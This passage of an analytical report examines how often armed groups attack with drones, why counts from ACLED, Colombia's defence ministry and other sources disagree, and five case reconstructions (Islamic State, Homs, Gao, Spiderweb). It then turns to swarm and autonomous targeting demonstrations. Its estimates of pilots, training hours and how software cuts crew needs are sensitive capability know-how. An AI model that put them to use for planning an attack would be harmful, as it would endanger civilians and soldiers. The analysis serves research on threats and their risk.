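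NCITE's *WEBINAR RECAP* (2026) describes the 221 attacks as roughly 13% of all drone attacks by organisations on the US list of foreign terrorist groups, which implies a worldwide total of about 1,700. The percentage is uncertain because unidentified groups carried out 136 of the 221 attacks, and nobody can confirm that all of those groups are on the list.

### Colombia and the rules of counting

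Two series for Colombia show how far totals can diverge within one country. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives both:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 | 3.9 times |
| Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 | 5.5 times |

The ministry's numbers should be lower than ACLED's. According to *Sistemas de aeronaves no tripuladas (UAS) con cargas explosivas* (2026), a study by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), they cover only "effective" attacks on the security forces, whereas ACLED also counts attacks on civilians and rival groups. The study gives another official figure for 2024, 119 reported incidents. That figure is not comparable with the 333 effective attacks of 2025, so the apparent growth of only 2.8 times is misleading.

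ACLED's coding rules explain part of the gap. Under the rules it published in June, ACLED (2026) counts all strikes by the same actors in the same place on the same day as one event. If an armed group hit one town with twenty drones on Monday and five villages with one drone each on Tuesday, ACLED would record one event for Monday and five for Tuesday. The count also depends on the size of a "place", because ACLED splits some large cities into neighbourhoods and treats others as a single location.

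The simplest count, which includes only events in ACLED's category for air and drone strikes, also leaves out mixed attacks. When fighters exchange gunfire and use a drone on the same occasion, ACLED files the event as a battle and mentions the drone only in the notes.

The ministry's count should be more complete because its soldiers know of attacks that no newspaper reports. But the ministry also wants a $1.9 billion anti-drone shield (The Rio Times, *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences*, 2026), which gives it a motive to overcount, though there is no evidence that it does.

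Despite these differences, several sources show drone use growing in Colombia. ACLED found it in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, a measure that depends little on how ACLED groups strikes within a day. A UN update, *Ataques con Sistemas Aéreos No Tripulados (UAS) con Artefactos Explosivos en Colombia* (2026), reports 121 attacks from January to May 2026, up 146% from a year earlier. The monthly number rose from 13 to 32. Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026) reports that Colombia's ombudsman later gave the same totals, so both sets of figures probably come from one count. EFE's *Más territorio y más drones* (2026) cites a separate study by a Colombian foundation that found a rise of 132%.

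The current rate of increase is harder to establish. Periódico Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia, se registra uno diario* (2026) puts this year's total at 358 by November. That daily rate is only about a quarter higher than in 2025, when the ministry counted 333 attacks over the whole year. Yet the same newspaper reports a rise of 140% for the period from 7 August to 11 November. Unless the 2025 attacks were concentrated in a few months, these figures probably come from series with different counting rules.

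### What reporters see

Most of these counts start from news reports, so they are most complete where there are many journalists. The introduction to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim that more than 90% of attacks by non-state groups occur in the Middle East and North Africa. But Horsey, who advises the International Crisis Group on Myanmar, then calls Myanmar the world's most active drone theatre after Ukraine. Haugstvedt's list has 27 incidents from Myanmar, about 2% of the total. It has 22 from Mexico, where officials have reported many more attacks but without the details Haugstvedt needed to verify them.

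The 90% claim is almost certainly out of date. Haugstvedt found that 8.7% of attacks took place outside the Middle East and North Africa, but Pakistan's 405 attacks and Colombia's 333 add up to 738 in 2025. For 738 attacks to be only 8.7% of the total, armed groups worldwide would have had to carry out nearly 8,500 drone attacks that year. The official totals may be inflated, but hardly by enough to make the 90% claim still true.

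Interceptions also distort the counts. Haugstvedt includes drones that defenders stopped, while ACLED files them under a separate heading, "disrupted weapons use". The choice could greatly change Pakistan's total. Baloch writes that security forces thwarted at least 375 attacks, without specifying whether these are among the 405. If they are, only about 30 got through. Dawn quotes the provincial police chief as crediting the police with thwarting 76. Armies and police have reasons to publicise interceptions, and outsiders can rarely verify them. The intercepted share in Haugstvedt's data rose from 21% in an earlier version, published in 2020, to 37.3%. Better defences or fuller reporting of interceptions could explain the rise.

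Reporters may also disagree about whether a drone was used. After the Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, in January 2026, ADF wrote that nearly a dozen armed drones took part. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, noted that some accounts described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades instead, and used the conditional phrase "if a drone was used". Counts of drone "incidents" can also include flights that were not attacks. Of 16 drone incidents that ACLED attributed to the Islamic State's West Africa branch, ten were attacks and the others were surveillance or intelligence flights (The Guardian, *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year*, 2026).

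Terrorism databases differ again because whether they include an attack depends partly on who the victims were. The Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center requires evidence that the attackers meant to coerce or intimidate a wider audience, and its criteria focus on attacks against non-combatants, although some attacks on soldiers qualify. Applying these criteria to Haugstvedt's list could remove many of the attacks on military targets.

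### More attacks, more drones or more deaths?

There is good evidence that drone attacks by armed groups have become more frequent. Every series that compares counts over time shows an increase, including those from organisations with no stake in the result. Both the number of attacks and the size of the increase are uncertain.

The data cannot show whether a typical attack now involves more drones, because Haugstvedt's coding defaults to one and ACLED does not record the number systematically. The UN update for Colombia lists two "swarm" attacks among its 121, including one in April that involved at least 15 drones and wounded two soldiers. In September, a raid on a garrison in the Catatumbo region killed three soldiers. A military source told the news agency AFP that the attackers had used at least 20 drones, according to Firstpost's *Colombia*. The UN defines a swarm as interconnected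 drones under a single command centre, which is hard to confirm from the ground, so the April and September attacks are safer to treat as massed attacks. They show that an attack with many drones does not necessarily cause many casualties. However, large raids attract more attention than small ones, so these cases cannot be used to estimate the average number of drones per attack.

Deaths per attack look at first as if they are falling:

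| Place and period | Attacks with a known toll | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2006 to 2023 | 623 | 494 | 0.79 |
| The same, without the two deadliest | 621 | 294 | 0.47 |
| Mexico, 2021 to 2025 | 221 | 77 | 0.35 |
| Colombia, January to May 2026 | 121 | 21 | 0.17 |

These rows cover different wars and use different counting rules, so they don't form a trend. Injuries don't follow the same order either. The Colombian attacks injured an average of 1.2 people each, compared with 1.4 in Haugstvedt's list, or about 0.9 without that list's two deadliest attacks. Measuring a trend would require counting attacks in one conflict by the same rules for several years. Colombia has no official statistics on civilians killed or injured by drones. UNMAS reports that drone casualties in the armed forces rose from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025, but the ministry recorded no drone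 attacks in 2023, so the UNMAS figures must include casualties from other causes.

Sudan is one place where deaths per attack have clearly risen. Drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, a 600% increase, while attacks rose by 81%, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Deaths per attack rose to about 3.9 times their previous level (7 ÷ 1.81). The figures combine attacks by the army and its paramilitary enemy, the Rapid Support Forces. ACLED traces both sides' drones to foreign states or networks linked to them, so Sudan shows how deadly drones can become in a war with state suppliers.

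Even a consistent average would not resolve the main uncertainty about mass-casualty attacks, which is how likely they are. The 121 Colombian attacks killed 21 people in total, so none came near 50 deaths. But if each attack had a 2.5% chance of killing more than 50 people, a run of 121 without one would occur about 5% of the time (0.975^121 ≈ 0.05). Haugstvedt's longer list, which covers a different mix of groups, gives a lower ceiling of seven such attacks in 623, or 1.1%. At either rate, doubling the number of attacks would roughly double the expected number of mass-casualty attacks.

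Drone attacks may replace other attacks, so a rising count does not establish that drones have added to the violence. Baloch writes that other kinds of bombing declined in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa as militants turned to drones, which suggests some replacement. There is no sign of this in Colombia, where UNMAS cites at least 414 incidents with improvised explosive devices in 2025, up from 167 the year before, though that total may include some of the drone attacks.

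A list of drone attacks cannot show whether drones replaced other attacks or added to them, because it leaves out the groups that never adopted drones. *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Ori Swed, 2019) set out a project to collect open-source data on when armed groups adopt drones and when they don't. The project has since produced the Violent Nonstate Actors Innovation and Adoption Dataset (VIA). *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed) examines why adoption varies so widely between groups. Because this research covers adoption, a researcher would still have to add data on each group's other attacks and its victims, before and after it adopted drones, to estimate what the drones changed.

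## Reconstructions of five attacks

Datasets show that drone attacks are becoming more frequent, but they rarely record where the aircraft came from, who trained the pilots or how long the pilots prepared. Reconstructions of single attacks can sometimes supply those details. The five cases compared here are the Islamic State's drone programme in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018, a massed attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, the attack on the Homs military college in October 2023, a raid with about 25 drones at Gao in Mali in March 2026, and Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025. Spiderweb was a state operation and is included for comparison.

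Each reconstruction covers how much of what the attackers used was available for anyone to buy, and what a state or a trained organisation added. It also covers whether the drones coordinated or people only launched them together, how many people were harmed, and who disputes the account.

### The Islamic State's drone programme

The Islamic State is the best evidence that an armed group can build a drone force from consumer products without a state sponsor. It mainly flew quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones that hobbyists fly, and obtained parts through front companies. In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) write that these drones required minimal technical expertise and had a disproportionate effect on the battlefield.

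The Islamic State's drone programme required much more than flying the aircraft. The group had no sponsor, but it did much of what a sponsor would have done. It put the programme under a central committee for military manufacturing, which standardised the equipment, and assigned a dedicated brigade to run it. It also controlled territory where its members could practise for years, often with little opposition.

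Human commanders did the coordinating, watching the fighting through drone cameras and directing their forces on the ground. Verbruggen found that no true swarm had appeared on a battlefield by 2021, when the programme was already over.

Nobody seriously disputes who flew these drones, but their effect is harder to judge. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025) reports that the United States admitted temporarily losing tactical superiority in the air during the battle of Mosul. The group's videos are poor evidence because it chose which flights to publish and exaggerated what they achieved.

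The death toll was modest for such a large campaign. Haugstvedt attributes 257 attacks to the Islamic State. Without the two deadliest attacks, at Marib and Homs, the list contains 294 recorded deaths for all armed groups together. If the Islamic State had caused every one of them, its average would be:

294 ÷ 257 = 1.14 recorded deaths per attack

The group's actual share must be smaller, since other groups also killed people, though the calculation omits unreported deaths. The programme made soldiers' lives much more dangerous and forced armies to adapt. The manufacturer eventually restricted flights over parts of Iraq and Syria. But the record contains no sign that the programme produced a mass-casualty attack with drones alone.

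### Two attacks in Syria without an agreed author

The January 2018 attack on Russian bases is harder to use as evidence because it is unclear who was responsible. The day after the Homs attack, Aron Lund of the think tank Century International discussed earlier drone attacks from Idlib, the rebel-held province in north-western Syria, including the drones sent against Russian aircraft at the Hmeimim air base. In AFP's *What we know about the Syrian military academy attack* (2023), Lund called the details of who had operated the drones "kind of murky" and wondered whether it was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the jihadist group that controlled Idlib, or Turkey, or both.

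An article in the American security publication Lawfare describes a 2019 attack on the same base as one of the earliest recorded drone attacks by HTS. The January 2018 attack came a year earlier, so this record doesn't show that HTS was using drones by then, though the group may have flown them before anyone recorded it.

The raid's significance depends on who was behind it. If HTS or another rebel group organised it with parts from the open market, it is early evidence that an armed group could mount a massed attack by itself. If Turkey or another state supplied the aircraft or the training, it shows only that states can pass their capabilities on to others. Several drones arrived together, but that fits either account, and we can't tell from it whether they exchanged information in flight. The scale of the casualties is a little clearer. AFP reported in 2023 that jihadist groups in the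 area had used drones against Syrian and Russian forces before, "but never with such bloody results" as at Homs.

Of the five attacks, only the one in Homs killed more than 50 people. On 5 October 2023, explosions struck a graduation ceremony at the city's military academy, where hundreds of cadets and an estimated 2,000 civilians had gathered. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024) verified 63 deaths, 37 of them civilians, including 19 women and three children. According to AFP, the Syrian government put the toll at 89 and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, at more than 120.

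The UN figure is best read as a minimum, because Syria did not let the commission into the country and the commission counted only deaths it could verify. Haugstvedt used 89 deaths for this attack in calculating a worldwide average of 0.79 deaths per attack, based on 623 attacks from 2006 to 2023. Using 63 instead would lower the average to 0.75, and using 120 would raise it to 0.84. Uncertainty about this one attack therefore produces a range equal to more than a tenth of the average.

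There is also some doubt about the weapon. Haugstvedt lists Homs as an attack with drones and missiles, whereas the UN commission says only that most accounts indicate armed drones. A month later, the Syrian defence ministry released a video that shows the ceremony and the aftermath but not the explosions. The commission judged it to be authentic but edited. Al Majalla's *Culpability over Homs drone attack shrouded in mystery* objects that the government published no pictures of drone remnants. But pro-government media had evidently shown some kind of picture of a drone, since a rebel leader quoted in Middle East Eye's *Syria* (2023) dismisses the one they showed as illogical.

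Nobody claimed the attack. Syrian officials first blamed foreign-backed armed groups and later named the Turkistan Islamic Party, a jihadist faction based in Idlib. Lawfare overstates the agreement among observers when it writes that they widely understood the attack to be the work of HTS. Rebel commanders told Middle East Eye that their drones had neither the range nor the carrying capacity for such an attack. The commanders had an obvious motive to deny involvement, but Al Majalla cites American and European intelligence sources who also considered the rebels' drones rudimentary. According to Al Majalla, the attack most likely came from inside government-held territory, where the possible culprits included the Islamic State and several rival pro-government factions.

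Some of the government's opponents blamed the government or Iran. Lund found it hard to believe that the regime would kill so many of its own officers. The reprisals fit several of these theories. Government and Russian forces struck about 2,300 sites in Idlib and western Aleppo that October, and the UN commission cites reports of more than 500 civilians killed or injured after the attack. Critics saw the attack as a pretext for the bombing. A group that governed Idlib would also have had good reason to keep quiet about an attack that led to such reprisals against its own population.

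If HTS was responsible, it had years of experience and, by the time it overthrew the government in December 2024, a dedicated drone unit and its own production facilities. The National (2024) quotes an analyst who attributes the group's skills partly to experience and partly to knowledge from the internet, Western military doctrine and other fighters. The newspaper calls speculation about Ukrainian help unfounded, because HTS was attacking Hmeimim with drones three years before the war in Ukraine. The dates show that HTS didn't need Ukraine's help to get started, but it could have received help later.

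The Homs attack probably involved drones and killed more than 50 people. But every suspect these accounts name is a state or an organisation with fighters and weapons, so the attack provides no evidence that a person working alone could do the same. It doesn't rule that out either, because the attacker is still unknown.

### Twenty-five drones at Gao

On 11 March 2026, the Malian separatist group FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against an army camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, describe the raid as the first drone swarm by an armed group in the region. ADF's *Malian Insurgents Attack With Drones* (2026) also reports 25 drones and places the raid in a series of FLA attacks on military bases that spring. Satellite images from the next day showed no major damage, and the Malian army also reported no major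 damage.

Lyammouri and Milnes explain in a footnote that they use "swarm" for any large coordinated launch. The raid fits the US Government Accountability Office's loosest definition, in which one ground station or one lead drone controls the group. It doesn't meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require autonomous aircraft that communicate in flight.

The attack may not meet even the loosest definition of a swarm, because the FLA reportedly used 18 pilots, or one for every 1.4 drones. If each of the two waves had about a dozen drones, nobody had to control more than one at a time. Lyammouri and Milnes take the number of pilots from a social media post by Wassim Nasr, a French journalist with sources in both the FLA and its jihadist ally JNIM, so it rests on one person's reporting. If Nasr is right, the FLA found more pilots to overcome the shortage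 that Kallenborn and colleagues described.

Some of the FLA's equipment is easy to buy. In other attacks it has flown small drones of a type that sells for several hundred dollars, along with a larger Chinese-made surveillance aircraft. The extent of outside help is disputed. The most specific evidence is an FLA spokesman's claim that Ukrainians trained its members for 30 days in 2023. According to Janes, Russia's Africa Corps alleged that Ukrainian and European mercenaries took part in a later offensive, in April 2026. This is weaker evidence, because Russian troops had just withdrawn from the city of Kidal and had reason to make their opponents sound formidable.

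The FLA also had help from another armed group, JNIM. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, Nasr described an agreement from early 2025 under which the two groups exchange equipment and capabilities. Although the FLA is one of the most advanced drone users among the world's armed groups, it had no bomb-makers of its own and relied on JNIM's.

Nasr thinks the FLA has become better at using armed drones but that its members are "not masters in the art". In February, the son of a senior FLA figure died while handling an armed drone during an attack. Such an accident harms an organisation and would probably end a lone person's plans.

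### The estimate of months to years

Lyammouri and Milnes's study for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, covers 245 strikes between September 2023 and July 2026. "Purple teaming" is a security exercise that examines attack and defence together. One of the study's main findings is that a capability seen in a strike reflects months to years of preparation. They argue that by the time a group shows a new capability in public, it is usually developing the next one.

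The strikes show when each group first did something new, but not how long it had practised. To estimate this, Lyammouri and Milnes used training courses, military reports and pilots' testimony from Ukraine, which give figures for hours of instruction, drones lost in practice and the number of people involved in each flight. They adjusted these figures for ten differences between Ukraine and the Sahel, including heat, dust and recruits' experience with video games, and gave each adjustment a best, central and worst case. They then worked backwards from the date of each strike.

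By this method, JNIM's first strike in September 2023 required about three months of preparation, and its first cross-border assault with drones and ground troops, in June 2025, about 14 months. The Gao raid required the most:

| Modelled preparation for Gao | Total | Per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of training | 8,600 | about 480 |
| Drones used up in training | 180 | 10 |
| People in the wider team | 54 | 3 |

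Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that the FLA may have begun to prepare as early as July 2024, 20 months before the raid. The FLA's predecessor carried out its first known drone strike that same month.

These figures come from a model, and nobody observed the training. The model would overestimate the preparation if the FLA trained its pilots less thoroughly than Ukraine does, which seems likely for a group with fewer drones to spare. It could also place the start too late if Ukrainians did train some of the pilots in 2023.

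The strike dates provide a rough check that doesn't depend on Ukraine. JNIM took 21 months to go from its first strike to the cross-border assault, and the FLA and its predecessor took 20 months to go from their first strike to Gao. Both intervals are of the same order as the model's estimates. But they include more than preparation time, because the groups were also fighting a war and may have spent months waiting for deliveries.

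Another of the study's findings suggests that preparation may be getting shorter. The delay between one group's adoption of a capability and the next group's has narrowed to as little as two months, and the Islamic State's Sahel branch began with more demanding operations than its West African counterpart had. Later groups may need less time because they can copy earlier ones. However, a group that first used a capability two months after another may have prepared for longer than that, since both may have been training at once.

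Lyammouri and Milnes also judge that a lack of drones, rather than a lack of capability, probably keeps these groups from carrying out more damaging attacks. They point out that Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and that an armed group could approach such numbers only with a state sponsor or its own industry. If they are right about the Sahel, restricting drone sales might achieve more than sceptics expect.

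Their own account of the April 2026 offensive is less clear-cut. The FLA's footage from Kidal shows only four drone strikes, and the account attributes this low number to shortages of operators and equipment and to unreliable aircraft. More drones would not relieve the shortage of skilled operators.

### What this implies for a lone attacker

The Gao estimate of 8,600 hours covers 18 pilots, so it should not be applied to one person. At 40 hours a week, the total would take a lone person more than four years, but one pilot's share is about 12 weeks of full-time practice. A lone attacker may well manage that, but would then be able to fly only one drone and would still lack the other 17 pilots and the rest of the team. Even if the team of 54 includes the pilots, 36 people had other jobs.

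The groups in the Sahel could also learn from their own attacks, which the training hours don't include. Lyammouri and Milnes classify as basic about 71% of the operators they could assess in 2024 and 43% in 2025. JNIM's first strike hurt nobody, and the group could try again the next month. A lone attacker who fails in public is likely to be arrested or killed, and so has to do all the learning beforehand.

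The Strategist disputes that many drones need many people, because software now lets one operator direct dozens. This is the most important objection to extending the Sahel finding to individuals. Almost all of the 8,600 hours are for teaching people to fly by hand, so software that did the flying would remove much of that time.

Paterson and Khalil don't think the software is as easy to use as the aircraft. They write that developing autonomous navigation with AI takes advanced coding ability, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test. AI models can now help a great deal with the coding, but they can't supply a test site or make repeated test flights less conspicuous. Someone who downloads finished software, like the second rescue team in the earlier example, would need less coding ability, specialist knowledge and testing. Autonomy doesn't make explosives easier to obtain, and the Strategist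 itself says the threat from them "must not be overstated" because Australia controls them tightly.

Paterson and Khalil report that extremist plots involving drones in countries at peace have increased sharply over the past five years, and list plots that police stopped in Britain, the United States, Belgium and Australia. They conclude that domestic extremists will not be able to match what armies do on the battlefield. The arrests show growing interest, but not whether the plots would have worked.

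Long preparation adds to the risk of discovery, which offers some reassurance about massed attacks by individuals but less about simple attacks. The model estimates that JNIM, already an experienced insurgent group with weapons and a place to train, took three months to prepare its first strike. The raid at Gao shows that long preparation does not guarantee many victims. Nobody knows how long the Homs attackers prepared.

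### Operation Spiderweb as a comparison

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine struck several Russian airbases with 117 drones, according to The Strategist. The operation is the standard example of how cheap drones can damage expensive aircraft. The drones were small and reportedly used open-source autopilot software. But Ukraine also relied on state resources to plan and carry out a covert operation deep inside Russia during a war, including intelligence, money and trained pilots that no armed group in the Sahel has.

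Spiderweb was a massed attack, but there is no good evidence that it was a swarm. Human pilots flew the drones, and The Strategist reports that terminal guidance kept the drones on target after the pilots lost contact. This guidance works separately in each drone.

The operation also provides little evidence about mass casualties, because its targets were military aircraft and its planners would have measured success in damaged bombers rather than people killed. Ukraine took responsibility, so unlike in the Homs attack, there is no dispute about who the attacker was.

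The 117 drones used in the raid were about 0.005% of the 2.2 million that Ukraine is thought to have made the year before, so a shortage of drones can't have limited the operation. Secrecy, planning and the number of pilots are more plausible limits. This doesn't refute Lyammouri and Milnes, because an insurgency with only a few dozen drones can run out. But it suggests that a group with unlimited cheap drones would soon be limited by something else.

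Paterson and Khalil call Spiderweb a blueprint for attacks inside and outside war zones, but in the same passage they say domestic extremists can't replicate battlefield capabilities. Both statements can be true only if having a blueprint falls far short of being able to use it. The idea behind Spiderweb became public within days, but an organisation like the one that carried it out is as hard to assemble as before.

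### From possible to likely

| Attack | Who carried it out | Help from a state | Who or what coordinated the drones | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014 to 2018 | An armed group that held cities | None known | People | Fewer than 294 recorded deaths in 257 attacks |
| Russian bases, January 2018 | Disputed | Suspected | Unknown | Less deadly than Homs |
| Homs, October 2023 | Disputed | Alleged | Unknown | 63 verified deaths, perhaps more than 120 |
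| Gao, March 2026 | The FLA | Training claimed, but disputed | 18 pilots | No major visible damage |
| Spiderweb, June 2025 | Ukraine | A state operation | Pilots, with terminal guidance | Damage to airbases |

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible, even if other groups later fail at it. The Islamic State proved that a group without a sponsor can fly consumer drones in combat for years. If the reports from Gao are accurate, an armed group can assemble enough pilots to launch about 25 drones in one raid. None of the five cases proves that an unsupported individual can carry out a mass-casualty attack with drones, and none involved a confirmed swarm.

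A single case can't show how likely such an attack is. The reconstruction of the Gao attack would be the same whether the FLA was the only group that had ever tried to train 18 pilots or 49 others had tried and given up. Cases also become famous because they are extreme, so someone who had read only about Homs would expect drone attacks to be far deadlier than they usually are.

It is also impossible to tell from a single case which factor made the difference. At Gao, the FLA had cheap drones, many pilots, an alliance with JNIM, a place to train and possibly Ukrainian instruction, all at once. Removing any one of them might have prevented the raid or changed nothing.

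JNIM and the FLA make a more informative comparison because they fight the same army in the same country and can buy from the same markets. JNIM started about ten months earlier and carries out far more strikes, but Lyammouri and Milnes found that it had shown no new capability for over a year, while the FLA overtook it. Access to commodity drones can't explain that difference, because both groups have it.

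The FLA may also have had better instruction or more suitable recruits, or JNIM may have chosen to stop developing. Lyammouri and Milnes note that JNIM's preferred type of attack lets it reuse the same drone, which suits a group that wants to strike often with a limited stock. Two groups are too few to separate these explanations, and they have not been independent cases since their 2025 agreement, because they now share what they know.

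## Public demonstrations of swarm and targeting software

Whether software could replace many of the 18 pilots reportedly used at Gao depends on how well it performs and who can get it. Armed forces, companies and researchers have publicly demonstrated much of this software. Most demonstrations involved few aircraft, and people did more of the work than the headlines suggest.

### Ukraine's coordinated drones

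The best evidence comes from combat. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, describes Ukrainian units that had flown coordinated groups of drones against Russian positions for much of the previous year. Analysts told the newspaper they knew of no earlier routine use of swarms in combat. One officer said his unit had used swarm software made by the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times. He usually flew three drones with it, and other units had flown as many as eight. The company's largest test involved 25 drones.

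An operator gives the drones an area to search and the command to engage. The drones decide the order and timing among themselves, and adapt if one runs low on battery. Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, says this falls short of a full swarm, which many people would take to mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting on their own. He still finds even a little autonomous teamwork impressive. Three drones coordinating this way meet the definition that Verbruggen and Kallenborn share, so his objection is mainly about scale. Scale matters a great deal for mass casualties, because three coordinated drones can do little that three pilots flying one drone each could not.

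With the software, a three-drone mission takes a planner, an operator and a navigator. The officer said it would take nine people without it. That cuts the crew by two-thirds but still leaves one person for each aircraft, and the ratio improves only if the same three people can handle more drones. Swarmer's chief executive says one pilot can work with many drones, but To Vima gives no crew size for the flights with eight drones.

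Larger groups are also harder to connect. At one stage the Ukrainian drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If every drone in a group of *n* exchanges messages with every other, the number of links is:

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Three drones have 3 possible links between pairs, eight have 28, 25 have 300 and a hundred have 4,950. Engineers can design around this growth, but success with three drones is weak evidence that a system will work with a hundred. Swarmer said in 2025 that it was preparing a test of more than 100 drones.

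By the company's own count, its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or about 110 a day (Fink and Westlake, 2026, *NATO Drones*). Fink and Westlake acknowledge that they develop such systems, and they are urging NATO to adopt them. The total is not a count of swarm flights, because a "supported" mission may have involved a single drone, and the Wall Street Journal dates the first use of the coordination technology to several months after April 2024. Fink and Westlake describe an operator who confirms the target and decides whether to engage.

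Independent researchers were more cautious. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that swarming was still at the stage of small experiments. The paper draws on dozens of interviews and covers events up to about the end of 2024. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, though commentators called the attack a seminal moment.

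Progress since then is harder to put dates on. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported clear advances after interviewing Swarmer in spring 2026, but found nobody willing to predict when the shift to swarms would be complete.

### Tests and trials elsewhere

In 2016 the US military released more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets, and the Defense Department said they made decisions collectively and flew in formation. In 2025, according to To Vima, analysts still knew of no regular combat use of swarms outside Ukraine. Israeli officials told local media in 2021 that their forces had used a swarm in Gaza, but they seem not to have discussed it since. Some experts take this silence as a sign of technical problems, but it is weak evidence because armies also avoid discussing systems that work.

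Sweden's demonstration used far fewer drones than its system can reportedly control. In January 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described a video of ten quadcopters that flew over snowy forest and sent pictures to operators on the ground. The manufacturer had planned the flight. heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab* reports that the same system lets one soldier control up to 100 reconnaissance drones.

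A year later, the company Auterion announced a live-fire test at a military range in Florida in which one operator commanded three drones against three separate targets. According to Prus, in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, the company called this the first true "one-to-many" lethal strike by small, expendable drones. It is doubtful that this was the first, since Ukrainian operators had been giving a single command to several armed drones for more than a year. The test does show that one person can direct three drones when the targets are known and a military team has prepared the range.

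Civilian researchers have described more modest flights in much more detail. *ADAPT* (Davila, VanPelt and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a free camera and computing system for disaster response on a single drone in Alaska. The drone flew a programmed back-and-forth route along a river on autopilot while observers kept it in sight.

| Demonstration | Aircraft | What people did | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
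| US military, 2016 | More than 100 | Released them from three jets | Military test |
| Disaster-response project, 2021 | 1 | Programmed the route and watched | Alaskan river |
| Saab, January 2025 | 10 | Received video on the ground | Snowy forest |
| Ukraine, reported September 2025 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Chose the area and gave the command to engage | Combat |
| Auterion, January 2026 | 3 | One operator commanded all three | Military range |
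| Scaleout, January 2026 | 1 | Set the limits, started the mission and stood by | Snowy test range |

Only the demonstrations outside combat used ten or more drones; the combat flights used a handful. None of the demonstrations listed here showed a large group of drones choosing its own targets.

### A drone that chose its own target

The demonstration in the last row of the table attracted the most attention, although newspapers reported it only in September 2026. A small drone with software from the Swedish company Scaleout flew over a test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and struck it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that people defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by throughout but never took over.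 The headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

People had therefore already made part of the choice by deciding where the drone could look, and they knew that nothing on the range was worth protecting. Within those limits the software selected the target, which is more than terminal guidance does. InternetUA concludes that a small aircraft can do this without a data link, but the link stayed open during the trial, so the result without one is unknown. The aircraft maker's press release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

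Earlier weapons could also select targets. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. A working radar can be detected by its transmissions, but a parked vehicle has to be distinguished from everything else in the image. The advance in Sweden was to do that with a small model on a small drone.

Reports of the same thing in combat are much less certain. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that ten drones selected and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, with no human involved in the final decision. Ukraine has not confirmed this and officially says it fields no such systems. The article calls the ten drones a small swarm but also says that they cut their communications link. If that included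 the links between them, they were searching the same area independently, not as a swarm.

Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reported Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that local officials concluded a Russian drone had been fully autonomous because they found a small computer in its wreckage. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. The computer could have run vision software, but a drone would also need one for terminal guidance to a target picked by a person. Small Wars Journal points out that autonomous flights may leave no operator logs or video, so outsiders may never be able to settle such cases.

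### What a detection model puts out

In Scaleout's demonstration, the operator's screen shows an abbreviation for the type of vehicle and a probability of 89%, according to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026). A detection model produces only a position, a label and a score for each object in the picture. A related kind of model colours in regions instead of drawing boxes. Davila and colleagues built one that marks the frozen parts of a river, and trained it on photographs in which people had painted over the ice.

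The score measures how closely something resembles the examples in the training data, and it may not match the real chance that the label is right. Even a good model can be wrong most of the time when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a mountain rescue team divides its aerial photographs into 10,000 patches, ten of which contain a person. With invented error rates, the model finds nine of the ten people and wrongly marks 1% of the other patches:

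false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

The false alarms are acceptable to the rescue team, because a volunteer looks through 109 pictures instead of 10,000. A system that acted on every alert would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. This problem hardly appears on a test range with a few large vehicles on snow.

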